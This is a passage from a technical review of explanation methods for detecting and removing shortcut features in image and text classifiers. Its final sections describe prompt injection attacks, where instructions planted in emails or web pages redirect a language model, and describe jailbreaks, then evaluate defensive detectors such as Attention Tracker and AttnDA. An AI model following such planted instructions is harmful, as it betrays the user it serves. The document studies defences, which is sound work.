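In the original method, a person reads the eigenvalues for each class, which takes too long for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated this step by scoring how clearly the maps of a class fall into separate groups. If each map is reduced to a single number $x$, the score is essentially

$$\frac{\sum_k (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sum_k\sum_{x\in k}(x-\mu_k)^2}$$

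where $\mu_k$ is the average of group $k$ and $\mu$ is the average of all the maps. The score is high when the groups are far apart and each is compact. The researchers average it over several ways of grouping the maps, then inspect the classes with the highest scores.

They found a watermark on garbage trucks, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, a grey border around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. The laptop class contained many near-identical computer-generated pictures of a laptop lid. To check the ranking, they looked for shortcuts by hand in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a shortcut. In the other two sets, the score was little better than chance at identifying classes with shortcuts, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had shortcuts.

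A test with a planted shortcut produced similar errors. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured 20% of the examples of one digit. They measured accuracy on test images in which every digit had that colour. Six networks had clearly separated maps, and accuracy fell below 30% for five of them. The sixth, where the coloured digit was 1, was much less affected. The network with coloured 8s had a separation score close to zero but often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, so a low score does not prove that a class has no shortcut.

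Large groups can also be harmless. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third consisted of bare male chests. A person still has to decide which groups reveal a shortcut. The bare-chest group was easier to separate using maps of an intermediate layer than maps of the pixels. Delzer and Bender explain that deeper layers often represent different properties in separate channels, so their maps can distinguish two features that occupy the same pixels.

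Anders and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use attribution maps. It flags images whose internal activations are far from the class average in the direction in which they vary most. When the researchers put a small patch on 10% of all images and relabelled them as aeroplanes, the method detected them perfectly (AUC 1.0), because a relabelled image of a frog, for example, looks odd among aeroplanes. When they put the patch on a quarter of the real aeroplanes, the AUC was barely above 0.5, because those images still looked like aeroplanes.

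### Removing a shortcut from a trained network

After finding a shortcut, Anders and colleagues removed it from the trained network in two ways. One of these, augmentative compensation, adds the artefact, such as a watermark, to images of every class and continues training, so that the artefact no longer indicates any one class. On coloured digits, the original networks scored as low as 10% when every test digit had the misleading colour. After further training, they all scored nearly as well on these digits as on normal test data, where accuracy was about 99%.

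Projective compensation needs no further training. It takes the activations of one layer for images of a single class and trains a linear classifier to separate those with the artefact from those without. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $v$ that stands for the artefact. A new step after that layer replaces each vector of activations $a$ with

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top(a-z)$$

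where $z$ is the average activation of the images without the artefact. This sets the component along $v$ to its usual value in clean images and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

Suppose the layer has two activations, one for the mountain bike and one for the grey border, with $a = (3, 5)$ and $z = (2, 1)$. If the classifier learns the direction $v = (0, 1)$, the result is $(3, 1)$, which removes the border and keeps the bike. If it learns $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the result is $(0.72, 1.96)$, which removes most of the evidence for the bike and leaves some of the border. Delzer and Bender point out that the method needs the shortcut and core features to have nearly perpendicular directions, which may not hold in small datasets. The method also applies the same projection to every class, although a shortcut for one class may be a core feature of another.

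The results on ImageNet were mixed. Augmentative compensation brought accuracy on images with a pasted jigsaw pattern back up to about 50%, while accuracy collapsed in a network given the same extra training without the pasted patterns. The Chinese characters also became less misleading, but the method gave little or no benefit for the garbage truck watermark or for small artefacts such as rounded corners, which had hardly misled the original network.

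To test projective compensation, the researchers added the mannequin-head direction to the activations of images from 100 classes. In one layer, this lowered the average score for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. The projection restored the scores to 0.87 and 0.11. This test is partly circular because it adds and removes the same direction, so the scores would recover even if $v$ did not represent mannequin heads. Anders and colleagues therefore used LRP maps to check that the direction responded to the heads and that the corrected network relied on them less. The same check showed that the direction for rounded corners also represented a blue stole, because every example showed the same person wearing it.

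### When almost every image has the shortcut

Delzer and Bender tested these tools under conditions that are common in medicine, with few images, a very strong shortcut and the same shortcut in the validation data. They compared five ways to correct a trained image classifier. Four of them need labels that show which images contain the shortcut, so they ran each of those once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups. In a simpler demonstration, where half of the handwritten zeros were red, the maps had formed two clear clusters, but a handful of exceptions is much less likely to form its own cluster.

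Explanation-based methods generally did better than GroupDRO and another method that doesn't use explanations. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates slightly altered images that change the model's answer and uses them as extra training data. It was also the only method that didn't need the shortcut labels. However, it uses altered images instead of attribution maps, so its success is not evidence that the maps can find a shortcut.

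### Testing people who don't know the shortcut

The discoveries on PASCAL VOC and ImageNet show that maps can reveal an unknown shortcut, but not how often they miss one. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on models with planted shortcuts.

They used X-rays of children's hands, which show the stage of bone development, X-rays of knees with different degrees of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they took images without it that the model had not assigned to the linked class $j$, added the shortcut to get $x^+$, and measured

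$$P\big(f(x^+)=j \mid f(x)\ne j\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class. They call this probability the spurious score. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

They then compared attribution maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They compared three pairs of maps:

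- **Known signal:** the shortcut model's map of an image with the shortcut, and an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. High similarity means that the method works when the user knows what to look for.
- **Cause for concern:** the shortcut model's map and a normal model's map of an image without the shortcut. High similarity means that the map gives the user no warning.
- **False alarm:** the two models' maps of an image with the shortcut. High similarity means that the user may suspect a normal model.

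The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad is the smoothed gradient from the comparison on skin images.

| Map | Tag, known signal | Tag, cause for concern | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known signal | Blur, cause for concern | Blur, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
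| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted a visible tag fairly well but a blurred background poorly. Across the three datasets, the known-signal scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. Part of this difference may come from the measure, because an ideal map for blur has to cover the whole background. An appendix table with unexplained labels also seems to give much higher scores for blur, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain.

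False alarms were a serious problem, because the maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it. On the dog photographs, the input-gradient maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.71 for models that relied on the tag. A user who saw a highlighted tag could not tell from the map whether the model relied on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits to the horse pictures are a better test, because removing the tag should hardly change a normal model's answer.

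The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning when the tag is absent, but most of the scores for the tag were between 0.3 and 0.4, which is weak similarity on their scale. The shortcut and normal models therefore produced rather different maps. But two normal models trained from different starting points might differ just as much, and the scores don't include that comparison. A user also normally has only one model, so they can't compare its map with a normal model's.

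The researchers also tested two explanation methods that don't use attribution maps. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and its scores for other concepts didn't indicate a shortcut. The influence rankings contained more images with the shortcut when the model relied on it, but users had to start with a test image that contained it.

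### What 200 participants could detect

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some normal and some with a shortcut. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group, chosen at random, that the models might rely on shortcuts, and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings:

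| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, normal model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led the uninformed participants to reject the shortcut model. Among those who knew about possible shortcuts, only people who saw TCAV scores gave it a median rating below 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective when people didn't know the shortcut.

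That seems right if the aim is to stop people from using a bad model, but the maps did make people less confident in the shortcut model. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the shortcut model a median of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a median of 4. The drop was not enough for people to reject the shortcut model.

The study also gave people a harder task than SpRAy does. SpRAy groups similar maps from a large dataset, which usually includes many images that contain the shortcut. A source tag that appears in a fifth of the horse pictures is easier to notice in a group of such pictures than in a few separate maps. But grouping can't help much if the maps don't highlight the shortcut, as with the blurred backgrounds.

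### A trained classifier instead of a person

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero et al., 2022) argues that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. It replaces the human viewer with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the explained model relies on a shortcut. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models it has not seen. A score of 0.5 means the classifier found no useful information.

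For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two datasets of simple artificial shapes. The shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole image. They computed the attribution maps with integrated gradients.

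| Explanation | dSprites, square | dSprites, stripe | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, stripe | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three kinds of explanation scored above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with attribution maps, even for images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to a class not linked to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would reveal the shortcut to a person.

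The two studies disagree mainly because they measure different things. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether maps look different and whether people notice, while Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a program can learn to tell the maps apart. A map can contain information that a person can't see, so both sets of results can be correct.

Cardozo's classifier also had a large advantage, because it learned from 140 models labeled by whether they relied on the shortcut. The shortcut could be missing from the image, but it was the same one in training and testing. Someone with a single suspect model and no idea what is wrong with it has no such examples. The classifier may also have picked up other effects of training on altered images, especially where it was almost perfect on unrelated classes. A stronger test would train it on models with one shortcut and test it on models with another.

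Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures because the scores have no clear baseline. In their test with artificial explanations, maps of noise scored 0.965 for a known signal, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal maps. With the new score, noise got 0.51 and the ideal maps got 0.82. However, Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity below 0.001 between two images of random noise, so the two teams probably calculated similarity differently. The example supports the call for a baseline, but it doesn't show that noise would have scored well in the original study.

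### A clue that is missing from the picture

Sometimes a model makes a mistake because the shortcut is absent. An attribution map of the test image may then be unable to show the cause. Suppose a model has learned to recognise sheep partly by a red patch, and its score is

$$s = a + 4\max(0,\ r-0.5) - 2$$

where $a$ is the evidence from the animal and $r$ is the redness of the corner. A positive score means "sheep" and a negative one means "cow". A clear sheep with the patch has $a = r = 1$ and scores 1. Without the patch, $r = 0$ and the score falls to −1, so the model answers "cow".

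At $r = 0$, the corner's gradient and its gradient times input are both zero, so the map highlights only the animal. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives the corner a score of zero. If the baseline were a picture of a sheep with the patch, the corner would score −2, which accounts for the whole difference, but only someone who already suspected the patch would choose that baseline.

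The patch does appear in the training images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore explain a prediction by highlighting parts of the training images instead of the test image. They start by measuring how much each training image influenced the model's performance on the test image:

$$C = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_{\text{test}}),\ \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_{\text{train}})\big)$$

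Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ are the network's weights. A small training step on the training image should reduce the loss on the test image if $C$ is positive and increase it if $C$ is negative. The method then computes the gradient of $C$ with respect to the pixels of an influential training image and smooths it with SmoothGrad. The resulting map shows which parts of that image matter most for its influence.

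Bacha and George tested this on a network that had to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep but not the test pictures, and the network often mistook the test sheep for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which did not reveal the problem. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the new maps of these images highlighted the square. Any ranking that put sheep first would have found such images, because the training pictures of sheep had the square, but the maps also showed that the square mattered more than the animal.

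They checked the pixel maps on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 pairs of training and test images. For each pair, they kept some of the training image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network for one step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest, and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The maps therefore identify pixels that affect what the network learns for a particular test image.

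In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Bacha and George put a coloured patch on a growing share of the training pictures of dogs. As the network relied more on the patch, the maps of the training images concentrated more on it. But the test images were ships with the same patch, so an ordinary attribution map might also have revealed it. The sheep example is the main evidence that the method can reveal a clue that is missing from the test image. Bacha and George did not test whether people who had not planted the square in that example would recognise it as the problem.

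## Text classifiers and language models

Misleading features are often harder to separate out in text than in images. A photograph of a cow still shows a cow without the grass, but a misleading word may also matter to the meaning of its sentence. For example, words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" are common in hateful posts, so a hate-speech classifier can learn to treat them as evidence of hate wherever they appear. It then flags harmless sentences that name a group. Deleting these words is a poor remedy, because whether an insult is hate speech may depend on its target.

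### Identity words in hate-speech classifiers

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. About 8% of the posts were hateful. They also picked 25 identity words from among those weighted most heavily by a simpler model that only counts words, and collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these words. The fine-tuned BERT flagged 22% of the articles as hateful. Nearly all of these flags are false alarms if, as the researchers assumed, the articles contain no hate speech except in quotations.

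Occlusion can measure how much an identity word $w$ matters. Let $s(x)$ be the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate", and let $x\setminus w$ be the sentence with the word masked. The drop $s(x)-s(x\setminus w)$ mixes the effect of the word itself with the effect of its combination with the words around it. Sampling and occlusion (SOC), the method that Kennedy and colleagues used, reduces this mixing. A language model proposes many alternatives $\tilde x$ to the neighbouring words, and SOC averages the drop over them:

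$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[s(\tilde x)-s(\tilde x\setminus w)\big]$$

Training then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on every identity word in the list $S$:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

A small example shows why the averaging might help. Suppose the score rises by $a$ if the sentence contains an identity word, by $b$ if it contains an insult, and by a further $c$ if it contains both. Masking the identity word lowers the score by $a$ in a harmless sentence and by $a+c$ in an insulting one. A penalty on plain occlusion therefore pushes both $a$ and $c$ to zero, and the classifier can no longer use the combination as evidence of hate. If one in ten of the sampled contexts contains an insult, SOC gives $a+0.1c$ in both sentences. This is zero when, for example, $c=3$ and $a=-0.3$, so the combination can still count as evidence of hate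 although the identity word alone does not.

Kennedy and colleagues compared the two penalties with deleting the identity words. They also trained classifiers on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, with a shorter list of ten words and 5,000 news articles. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Gab, hate missed | Gab, F1 | Gab model, false alarms on news | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront model, false alarms on news |
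|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 33.2 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 55.4 | 7.7 |
| Identity words deleted | 39.9 | 63.4 | 10.2 | 54.6 | 7.5 |
| Occlusion penalty | 30.3 | 64.1 | 10.6 | 53.8 | 4.6 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 31.0 | 69.5 | 16.8 | 55.6 | 6.1 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha=1$ | 30.6 | 66.7 | 9.9 | 55.0 | 4.6 |

On the Gab data, the stronger SOC penalty more than halved the false alarms. Deleting the words did almost as well on the news articles, but the resulting classifier missed 40% of the hateful posts. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that their method reduces false alarms while maintaining or improving ordinary performance. "Maintaining" is the safer description, because the weaker penalty raised F1 on Gab by 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs, and the stronger one lowered it by 1.2.

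The penalty also changed which words were most important to the classifier. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking, while "infection" rose 2,556 places and "poisoned" rose 357. The fall follows directly from the loss, so the rise of dehumanising words is better evidence that the classifier had learned from the context. But the penalty did not reliably improve performance on another forum. With the stronger penalty, F1 fell from 42.8% to 39.2% for classifiers trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, and rose from 53.8% to 56.8% for those trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab.

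Training with SOC took about four times as long as standard training and used 7% more memory. Training with plain occlusion took two and a half times as long as standard training. Neither method requires computing the gradient of a gradient, as a gradient penalty does.

A replication by Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), *Reproducibility Report*, had mixed results. On Gab, the weaker SOC penalty raised F1 from 60.1% to 64.2% and lowered false alarms from 29.5% to 25.4%. The occlusion penalty cut false alarms to 9.8% but also lowered F1 to 56.5%. On Stormfront, the stronger SOC penalty didn't help, with false alarms at 9.1% compared with 8.1% for plain BERT. On a set of tweets added by the replication, F1 rose from 51.6% to 66.4% with the SOC penalty and to 69.1% with the occlusion penalty. These gains are much larger than any on the original datasets, but they are for ordinary tweets and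 don't measure false alarms on harmless text about the groups.

### Shortcut words in language-understanding data

Kennedy and colleagues could list the problem words in advance, but in other tasks the shortcut words are less obvious. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences and must classify whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for the standard datasets, and they often used words such as "not" or "never" to produce a contradiction. A model can therefore guess many answers without comparing the sentences.

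Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for such words by comparing attribution with word statistics. For each word $w$ and label $y$, they calculated the local mutual information

$$p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

which is high for words that are both common and more frequent with one label than with the others. They treated the top 5% of words as likely shortcuts. They then used integrated gradients to find the words with the most influence on each prediction.

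On MNLI, a large inference dataset, the most influential word was a likely shortcut in 25% of the training examples, and at least one of the top three was in 66%. These shares are hard to interpret because the likely shortcuts include many function words, numbers and punctuation marks, which a random choice would often pick too. It is more telling that in 95% of the contradictions, the most influential word was in the second sentence, although a contradiction depends on both. Du and colleagues computed the attributions from BERT's output vectors, not from the words themselves. Each vector also contains information about the rest of the text, so a high score for "not" doesn't prove that the model relied on that word alone.

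Their remedy doesn't penalise the attribution map. It uses the map to decide which training labels to soften. An example gets a high shortcut score $b$, between 0 and 1, if one of its two most influential words is a likely shortcut and if its map hardly changed after the first pass through the data. The second condition reflects their finding that models learn shortcuts early. A trained teacher model gives each label $j$ a probability $p_j$, and a new model of the same design learns partly from the softened version

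$$\frac{p_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-b}}$$

If the teacher's probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, a score of $b=0.5$ softens them to 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. A score of 1 makes all three equal, so the new model learns very little about the shortcut from that example.

The table compares this method with product of experts, which uses no attribution and trains the model together with a second one that captures the bias. The hard MNLI examples are those a model can't easily solve from the second sentence alone. HANS contains artificial sentence pairs on which simple word matching fails. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, and in its symmetric version each shortcut word appears with both supported and refuted claims. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

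| Training | MNLI | MNLI, hard | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 84.2 | 75.4 | 52.2 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Product of experts | 82.2 | 77.1 | 58.6 | 82.4 | 58.1 |
| Softened labels | 84.4 | 77.1 | 58.0 | 85.5 | 57.9 |
| Softened labels, shuffled scores | 84.2 | 73.7 | 55.3 | – | – |

Softening the labels worked about as well as product of experts on the shifted tests and didn't lower accuracy on the ordinary ones. The last row is a control in which Du and colleagues assigned the shortcut scores to examples at random. Accuracy on the hard examples fell below that of plain training, so it mattered there which example got which score. But on HANS, the random scores still produced more than half of the gain.

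The method only partly removed a planted shortcut. Du and colleagues added a rare punctuation mark to 10% of the training examples with the label "implies" and to every test example. A plain model then gave that label to all the test examples. With softened labels, accuracy rose from zero to 30% on contradictions and to 18% on neutral pairs.

### Highlighted words and word lists

People can also mark the words that support the right answer, and explanation-guided training then rewards attribution on those words. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three ways to score words: gradient times input, the attention weights of the last layer, and a trained explainer. Only the first is attribution in the usual sense. Each scoring method was combined with six formulas for the difference between the model's scores and the human marks.

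They trained sentiment classifiers on short film reviews and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews. For natural language inference, they trained on one dataset and tested on MNLI. They also used contrast sets, which are test examples with small edits that often change the right answer. Consistency is the share of examples for which the model gets the original and all its edited versions right. The table shows results for some of the 18 combinations, as percentages averaged over three runs.

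| Guidance | Short film reviews (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI, F1 | Film-review consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 | 73.9 |
| Gradient times input, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 | 81.5 |
| Gradient times input, ranking | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| Attention, absolute difference | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 | 81.3 |
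| Trained explainer, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 40.9 | 29.3 |

No combination significantly improved performance on the familiar data. The gains were on unseen datasets and depended heavily on the formula. The ranking formula, which only requires the marked words to score higher than the others, was the best choice for inference but did worse than no guidance on all three unseen sets of reviews. With 18 combinations and three runs each, some may have done well by chance, although the absolute-difference formula worked well for sentiment with both gradients and attention.

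On the contrast sets for inference, guidance had almost no effect on consistency, the share of groups of related examples that a model gets entirely right. Consistency was 16.8% without guidance, 14.9% to 17.5% with gradient times input, and 19.3% with the best attention-based combination. However, guidance raised accuracy on the edited examples.

A word list can replace much of the annotation. Joshi and colleagues marked every word that appears in two standard sentiment dictionaries, so nobody had to read the training reviews. With gradient times input and the absolute difference, accuracy was 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews, about the same as with individual annotations. Consistency was slightly higher, at 83.5%. But the lists did worse on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation, typing errors and names. Only one of the combinations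 with a word list beat unguided training on these sentences.

On long film reviews, accuracy did not rise steadily with the share of training examples annotated. It was 92.4% with a random 5% annotated, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. Extra annotations should not normally reduce accuracy, so the drop probably reflects the large variation between runs or poor tuning. Which reviews were annotated seemed to matter more than how many. Annotating the 5% whose most important words had the lowest attribution scores gave 96.5%. On the artificial sentences, annotating only some of the training examples never beat unguided training.

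Joshi and colleagues also found that crowd workers needed about 110 seconds to highlight the relevant words in a sentence with a known label, and 141 seconds to label a new sentence. Thirty minutes of highlighting, enough for 16 sentences, improved accuracy on unseen datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling. This comparison overstates the advantage of highlighting, because new labels at first lowered accuracy, perhaps because the new workers judged sentences differently from the original ones. With more time, labelling helped more than highlighting on the film-review contrast sets. Consistency started at 71.8% and reached 77.1% after 48 hours of labelling, but never exceeded 73.8% with highlighting alone.

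### Which methods find a planted word

Attention and gradient times input both worked as targets for training, but this doesn't show that they find the words a model relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a protocol to test that directly. They made up new words, inserted them into copies of real examples, and let them determine the label by one of three rules:

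- **Single word:** the word alone gives the label.
- **Word in context:** the word gives the label only if a second special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two words are present, and their order gives the label.

They added these examples to the original training data, making it 20% larger, and trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. Both networks correctly classified at least 99.7% of new examples with the planted words, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted words were therefore the only useful evidence in these examples, so a good attribution method should rank them first. Precision is the share of the top one or two ranked words that were planted. The table gives precision on film reviews.

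| Attribution | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On the two-word rules, gradient size was the best method for BERT and one of the worst for the LSTM. The ranking also changed with the task. For the LSTM, gradient size found the single planted word in every film review but in only 37% of the Wikipedia comments in a test for toxic language. A developer who tested methods only on the single-word rule could easily choose the wrong one for a more complicated shortcut.

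Part of the explanation is that a network represents each word as a vector, and every method has to reduce a vector of gradients to one number. If the word's vector is $(0,1)$ and the gradient is $(3,0)$, the gradient has size 3 but gradient times input is zero. Averaging the entries of the gradient can also hide a large effect, because $(2,-2)$ averages to zero. With averaging, precision on BERT was only 0.34 to 0.46 across all the tests. Bastings and colleagues suggest that using the gradient's size works better for BERT because connections that skip layers make its gradients less noisy.

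The results for integrated gradients also depended on the baseline. The table's figures use a placeholder word, but with a vector of zeros, integrated gradients did no better for BERT than gradient times input. The rankings come from single training runs, so small differences between methods are unreliable, but the reversal between BERT and the LSTM is too large to dismiss.

Gradient times input often missed the planted words in BERT, yet in ER-TEST, training with it improved a similar network's accuracy on unseen reviews. As with the image transformers, training with an attribution map may help even if the map is not very faithful.

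### Screening prompts for large language models

Large language models have a different problem because they receive instructions and data in the same form. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts an instruction in an email or web page that the model will read, and the model follows it instead of the user's request. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. A defence can examine which parts of the prompt influence the model and look for signs of either attack.

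Token Highlighter, a defence against jailbreaks, uses input attribution in the strict sense. It computes the gradient of a loss that measures how likely the model is to comply, finds the parts of the prompt with the largest gradients, and shrinks their vectors before the model answers. Because it weakens suspicious words instead of flagging the prompt, a mistake leads to a worse answer, not a false alarm. *Attention Slipping* (2025) compared it with a newer defence, using settings that highlight a quarter of the prompt and halve the highlighted vectors. The researchers chose the strength that brought the attack success rate closest to the rate with the newer defence, so their comparison cannot show which defence stops more attacks.

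Attention Tracker, a detector for prompt injection, uses raw attention and not attribution. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that some heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. For each head $h$, let $A_h(I)$ and $A_h(D)$ be the total attention that the last token of the prompt pays to the instruction and to the data. The version in the released code computes

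$$F_h=\frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I)+A_h(D)}$$

and averages it over a few selected heads to get a focus score. A low score suggests an injection. If a head normally gives 0.6 to the instruction and 0.2 to the data, $F_h$ is 0.75. If an injected instruction reverses these weights, it falls to 0.25.

To select the heads, Hung and colleagues used 30 generated sentences, with and without a simple injected instruction. They kept a head only if the gap between its average scores for the two kinds of prompt was at least four times the sum of the two standard deviations. In Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, about 0.3% of the heads passed. Across five models and two datasets of short prompts, the method's AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00. A trained detector from Meta scored 0.97 on one dataset and 0.75 on the other. Using only the selected heads instead of all of them raised the AUC for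 Llama 3 on one dataset from 0.82 to 0.99.

These figures do not include the false alarm rate at a particular threshold, which a user of the detector needs to know. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 and raised no false alarms on two benchmarks, but it missed 69% of the attacks on one of them. An AUC of 1.00 means some threshold would have separated the attacks from the normal prompts perfectly, but the detector used a different one.

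### Detectors in agents

Many language models now work as agents that call tools and read long, structured results. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on three benchmarks of this kind: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject. They also proposed a modified detector, AttnDA, that uses every head and gives it the weight

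$$w_h=\frac{\mu_h^{\text{attack}}-\mu_h^{\text{normal}}}{\big(\sigma_h^{\text{attack}}\big)^2+\big(\sigma_h^{\text{normal}}\big)^2}$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the average and standard deviation of $F_h$ in the training data. A small added term keeps the denominator from becoming too small. The table gives the AUC, averaged over five models, after training on artificial prompts or on other examples from the same benchmark.

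| Test data | Attention Tracker, artificial prompts | AttnDA, artificial prompts | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker was only slightly better than chance. Hung and colleagues had found that the length of the data hardly affected the focus score, but their prompts were much shorter. In AgentDojo's long tool results, the scores for attacks and normal data largely overlapped. Some heads, including 42% of those in the smallest model, shifted the other way and gave the instruction a larger share of their attention during an attack. Attention Tracker discards these heads, while AttnDA can use them.

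AttnDA still needs training examples from the setting where it will be used. When it was trained on any of the other datasets, its AUC on AgentDojo was at most 0.65. The AgentDojo test has only 51 examples, but the 95% interval for AttnDA's AUC of 0.94 is about 0.84 to 1.00, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. Kawasaki and Lee report only AUC and give no false-alarm rate for either detector.

Both detectors add only a few milliseconds because they reuse attention that the model computes anyway. But storing full attention matrices raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, and memory limits kept the AgentDojo test small. The detectors need only the last row of each matrix, so better software could avoid most of this increase. They also need access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models do not usually provide.

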